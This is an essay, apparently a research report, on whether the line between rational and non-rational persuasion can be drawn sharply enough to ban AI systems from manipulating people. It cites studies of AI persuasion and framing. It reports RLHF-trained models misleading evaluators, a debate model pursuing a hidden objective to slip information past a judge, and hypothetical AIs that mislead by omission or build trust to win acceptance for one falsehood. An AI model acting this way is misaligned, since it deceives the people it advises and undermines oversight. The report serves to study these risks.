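# Whether the boundary between rational and non-rational persuasion can be drawn sharply enough for a ban on AI systems

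## What would a ban on non-rational persuasion forbid, and how sharp must it be?

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, without force. Advertisers, politicians, doctors and friends all do it, and conversational AI systems have become very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters chose the topics and had three weeks' notice, but the chatbots still moved listeners 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale of agreement.

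An AI system with that skill can persuade people of false conclusions as well as true ones. One proposed safeguard is a ban on non-rational persuasion. The system could offer evidence and arguments, but could not rely on mood, social pressure or wording chosen to favor its conclusion, even if everything it said were true. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes close to such a ban in its list of values for training language models. The list allows influence only through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and counts emotional manipulation, exploitation of cognitive biases and "undisclosed nudging toward conclusions" as violations. Whether anyone could write, obey and enforce such a ban depends on how sharply one can draw the boundary between rational and non-rational persuasion.

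### The terms

The definition of persuasion above is adapted from one by Daniel O'Keefe, which McKenna (2025) adopts in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*. O'Keefe counts only successful efforts, but the definition above includes failed attempts because a ban has to cover them too. O'Keefe also requires intention, which is harder to apply to machines. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions, and describe a workaround based on how a system behaves and what its training rewarded. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop the requirement and count any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, which would include giving a correct weather forecast. They doubt that such a broad ban could work, because almost anything might persuade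 someone of something, so the ban would either cover a large share of AI or leave many loopholes.

*Rational persuasion* is persuasion by evidence and argument that the listener can examine and reject. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (Mitchell and Douglas 2024) gives a more exact account in four conditions, which McKenna quotes. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if A causes B to adopt it; A does so only by giving B reasons for it; B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons; and A intends all of this. Mitchell and Douglas mean the conditions to capture the core cases, and do not claim that they capture every case.

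*Non-rational persuasion* is persuasion whose effect depends on something other than the support it gives to its conclusion, such as wording, mood or social pressure. It is hard to separate from rational persuasion because it is not always clear what counts as giving a reason. McKenna's example is a film of a factory farm with almost no narration. The film contains no explicit argument, but it gives viewers a reason to think the practice is wrong, and a viewer who changes their mind may be responding perfectly rationally.

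*Manipulation* is influence that is wrong or suspect because it subverts, tricks or pressures the listener's judgement. Philosophers' accounts of it differ, and it may not be the same as non-rational persuasion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide all persuasion into rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client's body in the same session.

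Non-rational persuasion and manipulation overlap, but they are not the same. Some non-rational persuasion is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists graphic smoking warnings that tell viewers nothing new, appeals to the Golden Rule that work more through feeling than through facts, and dressing up for a job interview. Manipulation can also work by giving reasons. McKenna describes a philosopher who gives a heavily slanted summary of the arguments for and against a favourite view. The philosopher may even count as persuading rationally, but is clearly being manipulative. A literal ban on non-rational persuasion would therefore forbid the smoking warning and might well permit the slanted summary. Lawyers would call the ban over-inclusive, because it forbids some harmless acts, and under-inclusive, because it permits some harmful ones.

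Few people would accept such a ban for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that rational persuasion is the only legitimate kind of influence a "radical conclusion". Anyone who wants to impose the ban on AI systems alone needs a reason that does not apply equally to people who use non-rational influence, such as a candidate who wears a good suit to make an impression. The best available reason concerns oversight.

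### An overseer who cannot check

Suppose an honest AI system reaches a true but surprising conclusion, and an overseer who cannot repeat all the work behind it must decide whether to accept it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people who use AI systems are often in this position, with a single model's answer to accept or reject. Researchers study a version of it called consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. When experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, judges do worse than when two models argue opposite sides, and many of the human judges' errors happen because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

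Suppose a hospital will give a new drug to 10,000 patients a year. The new drug kills 1 patient in 2,000, or five a year, while the old drug kills 1 in 2,500, or four a year. An AI system has found the difference and must advise a sceptical physician, whose own experience is little help. If the deaths are independent, the yearly count on either drug will vary by about two through chance alone, so the hospital would need about 36 years of records on each drug before the gap reached two standard deviations. The AI could send any of six messages.

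| Message | What the AI tells the physician |
|---|---|
| A | Both death rates, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2,500 |
| B | The new drug's rate in one of two wordings: "99.95% survive" or "five will die" |
| C | The true story of one patient who died |
| D | The same story, told vividly, at a moment when the physician is exhausted |
| E | That other hospitals have stopped using the drug, which is true |
| F | The five deaths on the new drug, without the four on the old one |

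Every statement in the table is true, so a rule against lying would let all six messages through.

The case for going further is that some ways of winning the physician over would work equally well if the AI were wrong. Patients die on the safer drug too, and a moving story about one of them would sway a tired physician just as easily. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it is stronger in the hands of the good side, at least under ideal conditions, while rhetoric has no such bias. If an AI system may use means that succeed regardless of the truth, the overseer's agreement stops being evidence that the advice is right. A system can learn to persuade this way without anyone designing it to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained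 on an imperfect reward from human approval learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

A ban risks leaving true warnings unheeded, which in the example leads to one death a year. Doctors do ignore good advice from machines. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI system's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also reports that when a question-answering model was rewarded purely for correct answers, its explanations generally failed to convince evaluators, who fell back on "unsure". *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026)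 describes a critic model that had considerably more difficulty persuading a judge to accept a true solution than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. These studies show that the truth can fail to persuade, but none tested whether a vivid story would have helped.

Too much trust is also a danger. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes an experiment in which a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations. An AI system that learned to push harder against sceptical specialists would presumably push just as hard on clinicians like these.

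*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that persuasion can work equally well for truth and falsehood. Chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. A model without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, with no significant difference in size. But the model relied mainly on factual claims, many of them false, and much less on emotion. When the researchers instructed a standard version of the model to use only accurate information, its power to promote conspiracies fell by roughly two-thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing the other side, while its power to debunk them held up. So requiring honesty restores much of the advantage of truth, even without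 a ban on non-rational means. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect, an average gain of about 4.6 points for the conspiracy, to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A ban that goes beyond honesty has to deal with paltering, which often looks like giving evidence.

### Three demands on the line

A line between permitted and forbidden persuasion is sharp enough for a ban if informed people agree on most verdicts, the AI system can tell whether a message is permitted before sending it, and an outsider can detect a breach.

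A line can meet the first demand and fail the others. Two reviewers who know both death rates may quickly agree on whether the omission in message F crosses the line, but an auditor who sees only the conversation cannot tell that anything is missing. The verdict on message D may depend heavily on the physician's exhaustion, which the AI may not know about and the transcript may not record. A line that fails the first demand fails the others too, because if informed people cannot agree on a verdict, there is no definite verdict for the system to predict or the auditor to find.

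Some of this trouble comes from the definitions. Mitchell and Douglas's third condition requires B, the listener, to adopt the attitude because of the reasons. But as McKenna points out, people may accept a message full of good arguments because it suits their politics. The AI would have to guess beforehand why a listener will accept a message, and an inspector would have to guess afterwards why they did. Drafters could avoid the guesswork by forbidding features of the message, such as anecdotes without figures, regardless of their effect on the listener. Violations would then be easier to see, but the ban would address the original complaint less directly.

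The legal form of the ban also matters. It could be a rule, whose content lawmakers fix in advance, such as a speed limit, or a standard, whose content judges or officials settle case by case, such as "drive reasonably". A bright line is a rule that leaves almost no room for judgement about whether someone broke it.

### Borderline cases

Jones and Bergen suspect that there is often "no bright line" between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as their example. They may well be right, but a vague category can still have clear members. Nobody can name the minute when day becomes night, yet midnight is clearly night. Similarly, a proof that the listener can check line by line is clearly rational persuasion, and a subliminal message of the kind depicted in films is clearly non-rational. A ban can be useful in the clear cases while people argue about the rest.

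Borderline cases defeat a ban when they are common, important or open to exploitation. There is reason to worry about all three.

The most common technique of persuasive AI, making many checkable claims, may fall on the border between rational and non-rational persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over the best debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across their experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with that effect. The data don't establish why. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or listeners may take quantity as a sign of a strong case. The effect looks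 rational under the first explanation but not under the last, although the transcript would be the same.

How much an unclear boundary matters depends on which cases it leaves in doubt. Uncertainty about the tone of a restaurant recommendation matters little. But if the doubtful cases include warnings about deaths, addressed to people who cannot verify them, a wrong verdict either blocks a true warning or allows an unreliable one.

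Exploitation is the worst of the three, because a system trained to win agreement may drift towards whatever the definition leaves open. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine this in debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Even a debater whose conclusion is correct chooses which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The paper models a debater with an official objective Φ, winning the debate, and a hidden objective Ψ. The debater considers only strategies whose expected score on Φ is at least a threshold γ. From these, it picks the one with the highest expected value of Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight it gives to the hidden objective. If many strategies clear the threshold, it can choose one that also serves Ψ.

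In the worked case, Ψ is the amount of information that the debate conveys to the judge about something other than the question at issue. The debater tilts its numerical reports by amounts too small to affect who wins, but the total conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Conveying information differs from changing minds, so the result applies to persuasion only by analogy. Still, it suggests a problem for a ban that tolerates small departures, since an AI system may send thousands of messages and lean the same way in each. Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy for their own case, which is to test for a persistent lean across several rounds as well as checking each report separately. Someone enforcing a ban on non-rational persuasion could try the same test on messages that are too borderline to judge individually.

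## Do definitions of manipulation sort the hard cases?

A ban on non-rational persuasion would cover the graphic smoking warning but not the philosopher's slanted summary, so its drafters might decide to ban manipulation instead. Most people already disapprove of manipulation, and the word seems to fit the summary better than the warning. But the drafters would then have to define manipulation, and philosophers have offered several definitions that conflict on cases an AI adviser could easily encounter.

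The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in March 2026, treats which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. Combining an absolute prohibition with a definition that covers every influence except coercion and rational persuasion would again lead to the radical conclusion that few people accept. A drafter can avoid this by allowing exceptions or narrowing the definition. Exceptions would again require case-by-case judgement, so a narrower definition looks more attractive.

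The entry also gives examples for testing definitions. In these, Irving has failed to persuade Tonya by giving her reasons, and he could turn to any of ten other tactics, including charming her, exaggerating, making her feel guilty, nagging, sulking, heightening a fear she already has and making her doubt her own judgement. Not everyone would call all ten manipulation, but a definition that leaves out most of them is too narrow.

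### Influence that goes around reason

Manipulation could be defined as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. This definition best fits the subliminal messages in films, which give the target no chance to think. Taken literally, it covers none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya thinks about what to do in every case. One could loosen it to cover any non-rational influence on the target's thinking, but it would then count the smoking warning and the interview suit as manipulation again. One could then widen "reason" so that some appeals to emotion count as rational, but deciding which ones is nearly the original question.

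A worse problem is that people can manipulate others by relying on their targets' ability to reason. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Gorin describes Jones, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. Jones has manipulated them, yet his plan depends on their ability to draw that inference.

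A defender of the account might reply that Jones subverts the voters' reasoning even though he doesn't bypass it, since they would choose differently if they knew more about him. Gorin answers with a candidate called Green, who cares only about global warming. She adopts the most popular position on every other issue, argues for those positions persuasively, wins, and starts cutting emissions against the wishes of most of her voters. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so the people who voted for them had good reasons. He still thinks Green acted manipulatively. Some readers will see her campaign as ordinary coalition politics, so that verdict is less secure than the one on Jones, but the Jones case is enough by itself to refute the literal version of the account.

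An honest speaker can do something similar. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives the name "rational manipulation" to cases that meet five conditions:

1. A aims to persuade B of a thesis.
2. A believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. A knows of something true that B might take as important evidence against it.
4. A deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead B.
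5. B has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

When A persuades B by leaving out evidence, everything A does say may be true, relevant and logically sound. Breakey still thinks that A usually wrongs B, who never agreed to hear a selective case and loses the chance to weigh all the evidence. B may also drop the resulting belief after finding the missing evidence, and may then stop trusting A.

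Message F in the drug example fits these conditions closely. The AI is right that the new drug is worse, and it may leave out the four deaths on the old one to keep the physician from dismissing a difference of one death. Whether the fifth condition holds depends on what the physician expects from an AI adviser. Breakey exempts salespeople and courtroom lawyers, whose listeners know they are hearing one side, and regards a doctor's role as ambiguous. The doctor may reasonably stick to medical science, but patients giving informed consent may expect to hear anything that would matter to them. An AI adviser's role is at least as unclear, unless its developer defines it.

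Breakey also exempts a speaker who leads with the strongest points, because nobody has unlimited time. This excuse weakens as a conversation goes on and the speaker has more chances to mention the rest, and it would seldom apply to a chatbot that can write pages in seconds.

Among non-rational influences, charm is harder to classify than the smoking warning or the interview suit. It comes first on the encyclopedia's list of Irving's tactics, but no law should prohibit a host from charming a shy guest into staying for dinner. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, would count much behaviour of this kind as manipulation, but he denies that manipulation is inherently bad and sees it as a "lubricant" that eases friction between people. A law that permitted only persuasion by reasoning would therefore wrongly allow Jones's conduct and wrongly prohibit the host's.

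### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. The requirement of covertness helps sort several of the cases above, since Jones hides his doubts and message F contains a hidden omission, while a smoking warning works openly. The definition also fits a common worry that digital systems may hold a great deal of information about a user's weak points while the user knows little about the systems.

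Definitions that require manipulation to be hidden leave out guilt trips and nagging, which are hard not to notice. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, and she cancels. Nothing about his method is hidden. Klenk adds a digital case. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they are appearing and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

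Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that nobody manipulated Janice or Zaire. On their view, a person who recognises an influence and gives in anyway has either faced something irresistible, which is coercion, or knowingly followed a bad reason. That may be a fair use of the word "manipulation", but a ban based on it would be strange, because it would not cover an AI system that openly reproached a physician until the physician gave in.

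Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target notices it. A car dealer's appeal to a buyer's pride would then be manipulative only if the buyer failed to see through it. If a ban used this definition, the same message would violate it when sent to a trusting user but be lawful when sent to a suspicious one. A developer could reduce its violations by teaching users to recognise its tricks. Extending the ban to attempts at hidden influence would fix this, but the ban would still not cover the guilt trip.

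### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting a person's "psychological levers", mainly belief, desire and emotion. Each has its ideals. A belief should be true, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals.

The ideals that count are the influencer's own. The appeal of this view is clear in *Othello*, where Iago tries to give Othello suspicions and a jealousy that Iago knows to be baseless. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* points out that the view also suggests a parallel with lying, since liars state what they believe to be false and manipulators encourage what they believe to be a mistake. This is awkward for a ban, because on this account a speaker who sincerely thinks that terror is the right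 response to a small risk does not manipulate anyone by spreading it. An AI system with mistaken ideas about how much fear a risk warrants could therefore frighten its users without breaking the rule.

Barnhill's variant adds that the shortfall must be of a kind that is typically against the target's self-interest, or probably so in the present context. This condition fits swindles well, but many people also object to manipulation for the target's own good. Those cases matter most here because the AI in the drug example is trying to help.

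The hardest cases for the view that manipulation is trickery involve pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Mark, a terrible cook, telling his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. If he means it, Carola's belief that he will do it is true and her fear is reasonable. Mark has manipulated her without trying to make any of her beliefs or emotions faulty.

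A different account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits an early version to Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who describe a doctor who will clearly be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best option, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Mark's threat also fits this account, unless it is severe enough to count as coercion. Iago does not fit, because he does not pressure Othello. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation.

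The obvious repair is to define manipulation as trickery or pressure. That covers far more cases than either does alone, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common, so it gives little help with new tactics, which persuasive AI may well produce. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) outlines a theory on which both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery causes a faulty state of mind, and pressure causes people to act against their own better judgement. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this view of pressure will convince people. Carola is a difficult case for it because, if Mark's threat is real, she may judge it best to eat the food.

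### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own account turns from the target's state of mind to the way the influencer chose the method. In the formulation in *(Online) Manipulation*, M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method; and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons S has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns M's method, so M can meet it while caring a great deal about S's interests. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level may believe that students have excellent reasons to eat it. On this account, the manager still manipulates them, because the salad's placement doesn't show them those reasons.

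*Interpersonal Manipulation* states the idea as a counterfactual. If the method had not revealed any reasons, a persuader would have chosen a different method, but a manipulator would have used it anyway. By this test, guilt trips and sulking are manipulative, and so is a politician who gives excellent arguments for protecting the environment purely because they win votes. Manipulation also does not have to be planned, since people can sulk because they want something badly, without thinking about how they are getting it.

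This definition is broad. Parents coaxing toddlers into coats often manipulate them under it, and so do lovers and bantering friends. Klenk accepts this, and treats manipulation as something that may or may not be wrong, depending on the setting. A marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits does not manipulate its readers, even without caring what happens to them. The definition may be right as a description of human life, but a law that used it would need a second definition to pick out wrongful manipulation, and what the law banned would depend mostly on that second definition.

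An AI model trained on human approval learns to repeat whatever earned approval. If the reward does not distinguish answers that won people over by revealing reasons from those that did so in other ways, the training process is careless in something like Klenk's sense. On his account, two systems could send the same sentence, one manipulatively and the other not, and nobody could tell which from the sentence alone. Klenk suggests studying the counterfactual with causal models of how an influencer chooses. That may be easier with software than with people, because an experimenter can rerun a model with a different set of options and see whether it still picks the one that works.

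### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers conclude that attempts to define manipulation have failed because there is no definition to find. Felicia Ackerman says the word has "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that it involves features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but no single feature is necessary or sufficient. Cohen also sees no sharp boundary, because influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to different degrees, depending on how far they treat a person as a mechanism to operate.

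Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, think that manipulation can be studied without an exact definition, much as geologists study mountains without one. They add that if no single element runs through every case of manipulation, no single moral reason can count against them all. For example, sulking to get one's way may always be bad and comforting a friend may be fine, although both are arguably manipulative.

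Lawmakers may not need a full definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that the everyday concept can be defined precisely, but he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which an approximate definition would be enough. Barnhill suggests, for many practical purposes, identifying the specific feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that kind is objectionable. Drafters who took this advice would ban particular practices, such as withholding a comparison figure, and leave the word "manipulation" out of the operative clause. The ban would be easier to apply, but it would not cover practices missing from the list.

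### Six messages, four accounts

The drug example shows how much the choice of account matters. Suppose the AI sincerely believes the old drug is safer, wants the physician to prefer it, and says nothing about its own methods. It would send message A because A sets out the reasons. It would send any of the other messages because it expects that message to work better on this physician. In message B, it uses the alarming wording, "five will die". The table shows whether each message then counts as manipulation.

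| Message | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both death rates | No | No | No | No |
| B: one chosen wording | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C: one patient's true story | No | No | No | Yes |
| D: the story told vividly to an exhausted physician | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| E: other hospitals have stopped | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| F: only the new drug's deaths | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

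All four accounts agree about message A and split on the other five. Comparing each pair of accounts on each message gives 36 comparisons, with disagreement in 17. Including the pressure column overstates the conflict, since most writers on pressure never meant it to cover all manipulation. Without that column, the remaining accounts all count D and F as violations, and disagreement falls to 6 of 18 comparisons. The accounts still disagree about the choice of wording, the moving story and the appeal to what other people do. These are all common in human persuasion, and a ban would have to deal with them constantly.

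Several of the verdicts could go the other way. Message B escapes the trickery account only if the AI thinks the alarm it causes is appropriate. Gorin describes a case that resembles B except in the doctor's attitude. A doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to give up a treatment he considers futile, so he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients die instead of saying that 90% survive. He knows she would insist on the treatment if she heard the other wording, and he is counting on the bias. If the AI were also counting on the bias, the verdict on B would change from "No" to "Yes". Message E counts as pressure only if the physician dreads being the odd one out. Otherwise it is evidence of what informed colleagues think. The verdicts in the carelessness column depend entirely on why the AI picked each message. If it had sent the two death rates merely because this physician responds well to numbers,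 even message A would be manipulation.

Two of the columns therefore require facts about the AI's aims, which it may not have in any ordinary sense. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish the general requirement that a manipulator be able to form intentions from more specific ones, such as Noggle's requirement that the manipulator intend the target to fall short of some norm. The general requirement has some intuitive support because, as the philosopher Marcia Baron notes, it would sound odd to apologise for having manipulated someone without meaning to. But an algorithm that tries out versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most could easily settle on tactics that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses: drop the requirement of intent, deny that the algorithm manipulates, say that it manipulates in a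 looser sense, or trace the fault to a designer who took too little care. The last has a practical advantage for a ban, since investigators can question a designer and read the design documents.

### The disclosure test

Since the definitions conflict, a drafter might prefer a test that people can apply without settling what manipulation is. One candidate is a disclosure test, which an influence passes if it would still work after the speaker revealed the method and if the speaker would be content to reveal it. Breakey uses a version called the "sunlight test", which rational manipulation fails because it cannot succeed with the listener's understanding and consent. If the AI added to message F, "I have left out the deaths on the old drug because you might think the difference too small," the physician would ask for the missing figure. A similar admission would not make message A less persuasive.

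The test avoids one fault of the hidden-influence account, because its result does not depend on whether a particular listener saw through the trick. It still gets Janice's father wrong. He could tell her that he was making her feel guilty on purpose, and she might cancel the trip anyway. He would be willing to tell her, since he thinks she ought to feel guilty. Some kind remarks also count as manipulative under the test. A compliment that calms a nervous guest may stop working if the host adds, "I am saying this to calm you down."

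Half of the test can be applied without knowing the speaker's intent. An experimenter could send one group of physicians a message with a note explaining its method, send another group the same message without the note, and compare the results. But the note has to be accurate, and a model's own account of why it chose a message may be wrong. The other half, whether the speaker would be content to have the method disclosed, is hard to apply to a system that may not have such attitudes. One substitute is to ask whether the developer would be willing to publish the method.

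### The symmetry test

Another candidate turns the original complaint about vivid stories into a test. Would the method persuade as well if the conclusion were false?

The answer depends on what counts as the same method. A physician who cannot check the figures would believe false death rates as readily as true ones, so even message A fails if the AI is free to lie. The test is useful only if the AI must tell the truth. Suppose it must, and that the rates are reversed, with four deaths a year on the new drug and five on the old. An honest message A would now favour the new drug, so it passes. Message B would say "four will die", which is hardly less alarming, and message F would report the four deaths and omit the five. Messages C and D could still use stories of patients who died on the new drug. Messages B, C, D and F therefore fail. Message E probably passes, if other hospitals look at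 the evidence before they drop a drug.

This test sorts the six messages more cleanly than any of the four accounts, but it also forbids some acceptable influence and permits some manipulation. A good suit flatters a bad candidate as much as a good one, so the test would forbid dressing up for an interview. It would also permit a case that Gorin calls Trust Me. A speaker plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time, and prepares by spending those months giving the friend sensible advice, sound arguments and easily verified claims. Each argument passes the test, because it would have failed had its conclusion been false. Gorin judges that the speaker manipulates the friend throughout, even though the speaker has to leave the country before telling the lie. An AI system that was scrupulous about small matters in order to win acceptance for one large falsehood would also pass.

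The symmetry test, unlike the disclosure test, can be applied without knowing what the speaker wants. An evaluator can make a system argue both sides of a question with the same technique and compare the effects, much as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. But the evaluator has to know which side is true, which is easy in an experiment and often impossible in the situations where an overseer most needs help. Trust Me shows why ignoring the speaker's purpose is a problem, because the wrong there lies in a plan that no single message contains.

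Each test catches the case that the other most seriously misses. The disclosure test catches Trust Me, because the friend would stop trusting a speaker who revealed the plan. The symmetry test catches Janice's father, because he would be just as frightened, and just as persuasive, if New York were perfectly safe. A ban on messages that fail either test would therefore cover both cases, but it would also forbid the suit and the calming compliment. A ban only on messages that fail both would permit the suit, but it would also permit what the father and the false friend do.

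## If every message is framed, can framing be regulated?

The disclosure and symmetry tests can show that a message fails, but they don't supply a replacement. To replace message B, the AI would still have to choose some words for the new drug's death rate. A frame is one of several ways to word, order or select the same facts, so a ban on all frames would leave the AI with nothing to send. A workable ban has to separate acceptable ways of choosing a frame from unacceptable ones.

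### How much wording matters

The best-known experiment on framing appears in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students were asked to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although both programmes save 200 people on average under either description. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups,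 including university faculty and physicians.

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) ran an experiment closer to message B, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups, including the physicians despite their medical training, found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying. Overall, 75% chose surgery under the survival wording and 58% under the mortality wording, according to Macchi and Zulato (2021) in *Numbers do not add up!*.

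Part of this effect may come from misreading. When Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students, the gap was even larger, at 81% against 20%, but some participants complained about the arithmetic. Participants given the mortality version read that 10 of 100 surgical patients would die during treatment, 32 would have died by one year and 66 by five years. The later figures include the earlier ones, but some participants added all three and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. Macchi and Zulato then gave new participants figures that did not overlap: 10 deaths, then 22 more, then 34 more. The gap almost vanished, with 71% choosing surgery under the mortality wording and 73% under the survival wording.

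The disease problem has no overlapping totals, so this explanation does not apply to it. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports that Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing studies found a reliable effect whose size depends on task design.

The wording of a question also affects the advice language models give. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law. One version of each scenario gave the chance of a good outcome, and another gave the chance of missing it. Seven models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their recommendations differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. Switches between yes and no were rare (0.63%). The most common change was from "uncertain" under the favourable wording to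 "no" under the unfavourable one. A physician who asks an AI about the chance of death may therefore get a firmer warning than a colleague who asks about the chance of survival, even if the AI adds no framing of its own.

Chandramouli and Gernand gave six older models four choices modelled on the disease problem. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses than when they were worded as gains. Letting the models read more about the options usually narrowed this gap. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 when it could read four extra items, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models in which framing did not affect the models that reason before answering. That may not hold for advice, since GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its recommendation in a third of Zhang and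 colleagues' cases.

### The inevitability argument

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a subtle, deliberate and non-coercive influence meant to get people to make better choices. Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing is not manipulative, because presenting a decision often means pointing people in some direction. A physician must give either the survival rate or the fatality rate, and a physician who gives both must put one first. These defenders ask why it should be wrong to make such an unavoidable choice on purpose.

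The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, where he cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. He could not avoid some bumping, but that does not excuse pushing his rival out.

The reply answers the general argument, but it doesn't yet give an inspector a rule to apply. Witnesses can often tell a shove from a jostle, but the sentence "five will die" reads the same whether the AI picked it to alarm a sceptical physician or because it always reports deaths. The man could also have tried not to bump anyone, whereas the AI has to choose some wording. For the AI, the equivalent of an accidental bump is a wording chosen for a reason unrelated to its persuasive effect, such as a house style or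 a coin toss.

The subway reply therefore depends on the speaker's reasons, which also caused difficulty for the trickery account of manipulation. But the question is now narrower, because an investigator needs to determine only whether the AI's prediction of the effect influenced its choice of words, not whether the AI has intentions.

The inevitability argument also depends on a very broad sense of "framed". *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) counts a news summary as framed only if it presents the story through an identifiable interpretation, for example by using evaluative words or assigning blame. One human-written summary of a BBC article reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a model's summary described a "growing scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi used a panel of three language models to label summaries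 and corrected the totals against expert judgements. They estimated that human writers framed 31% of summaries about health and science and about 53% of those about politics. Larger models often framed more, but models trained further on the human-written summaries framed less than their base versions.

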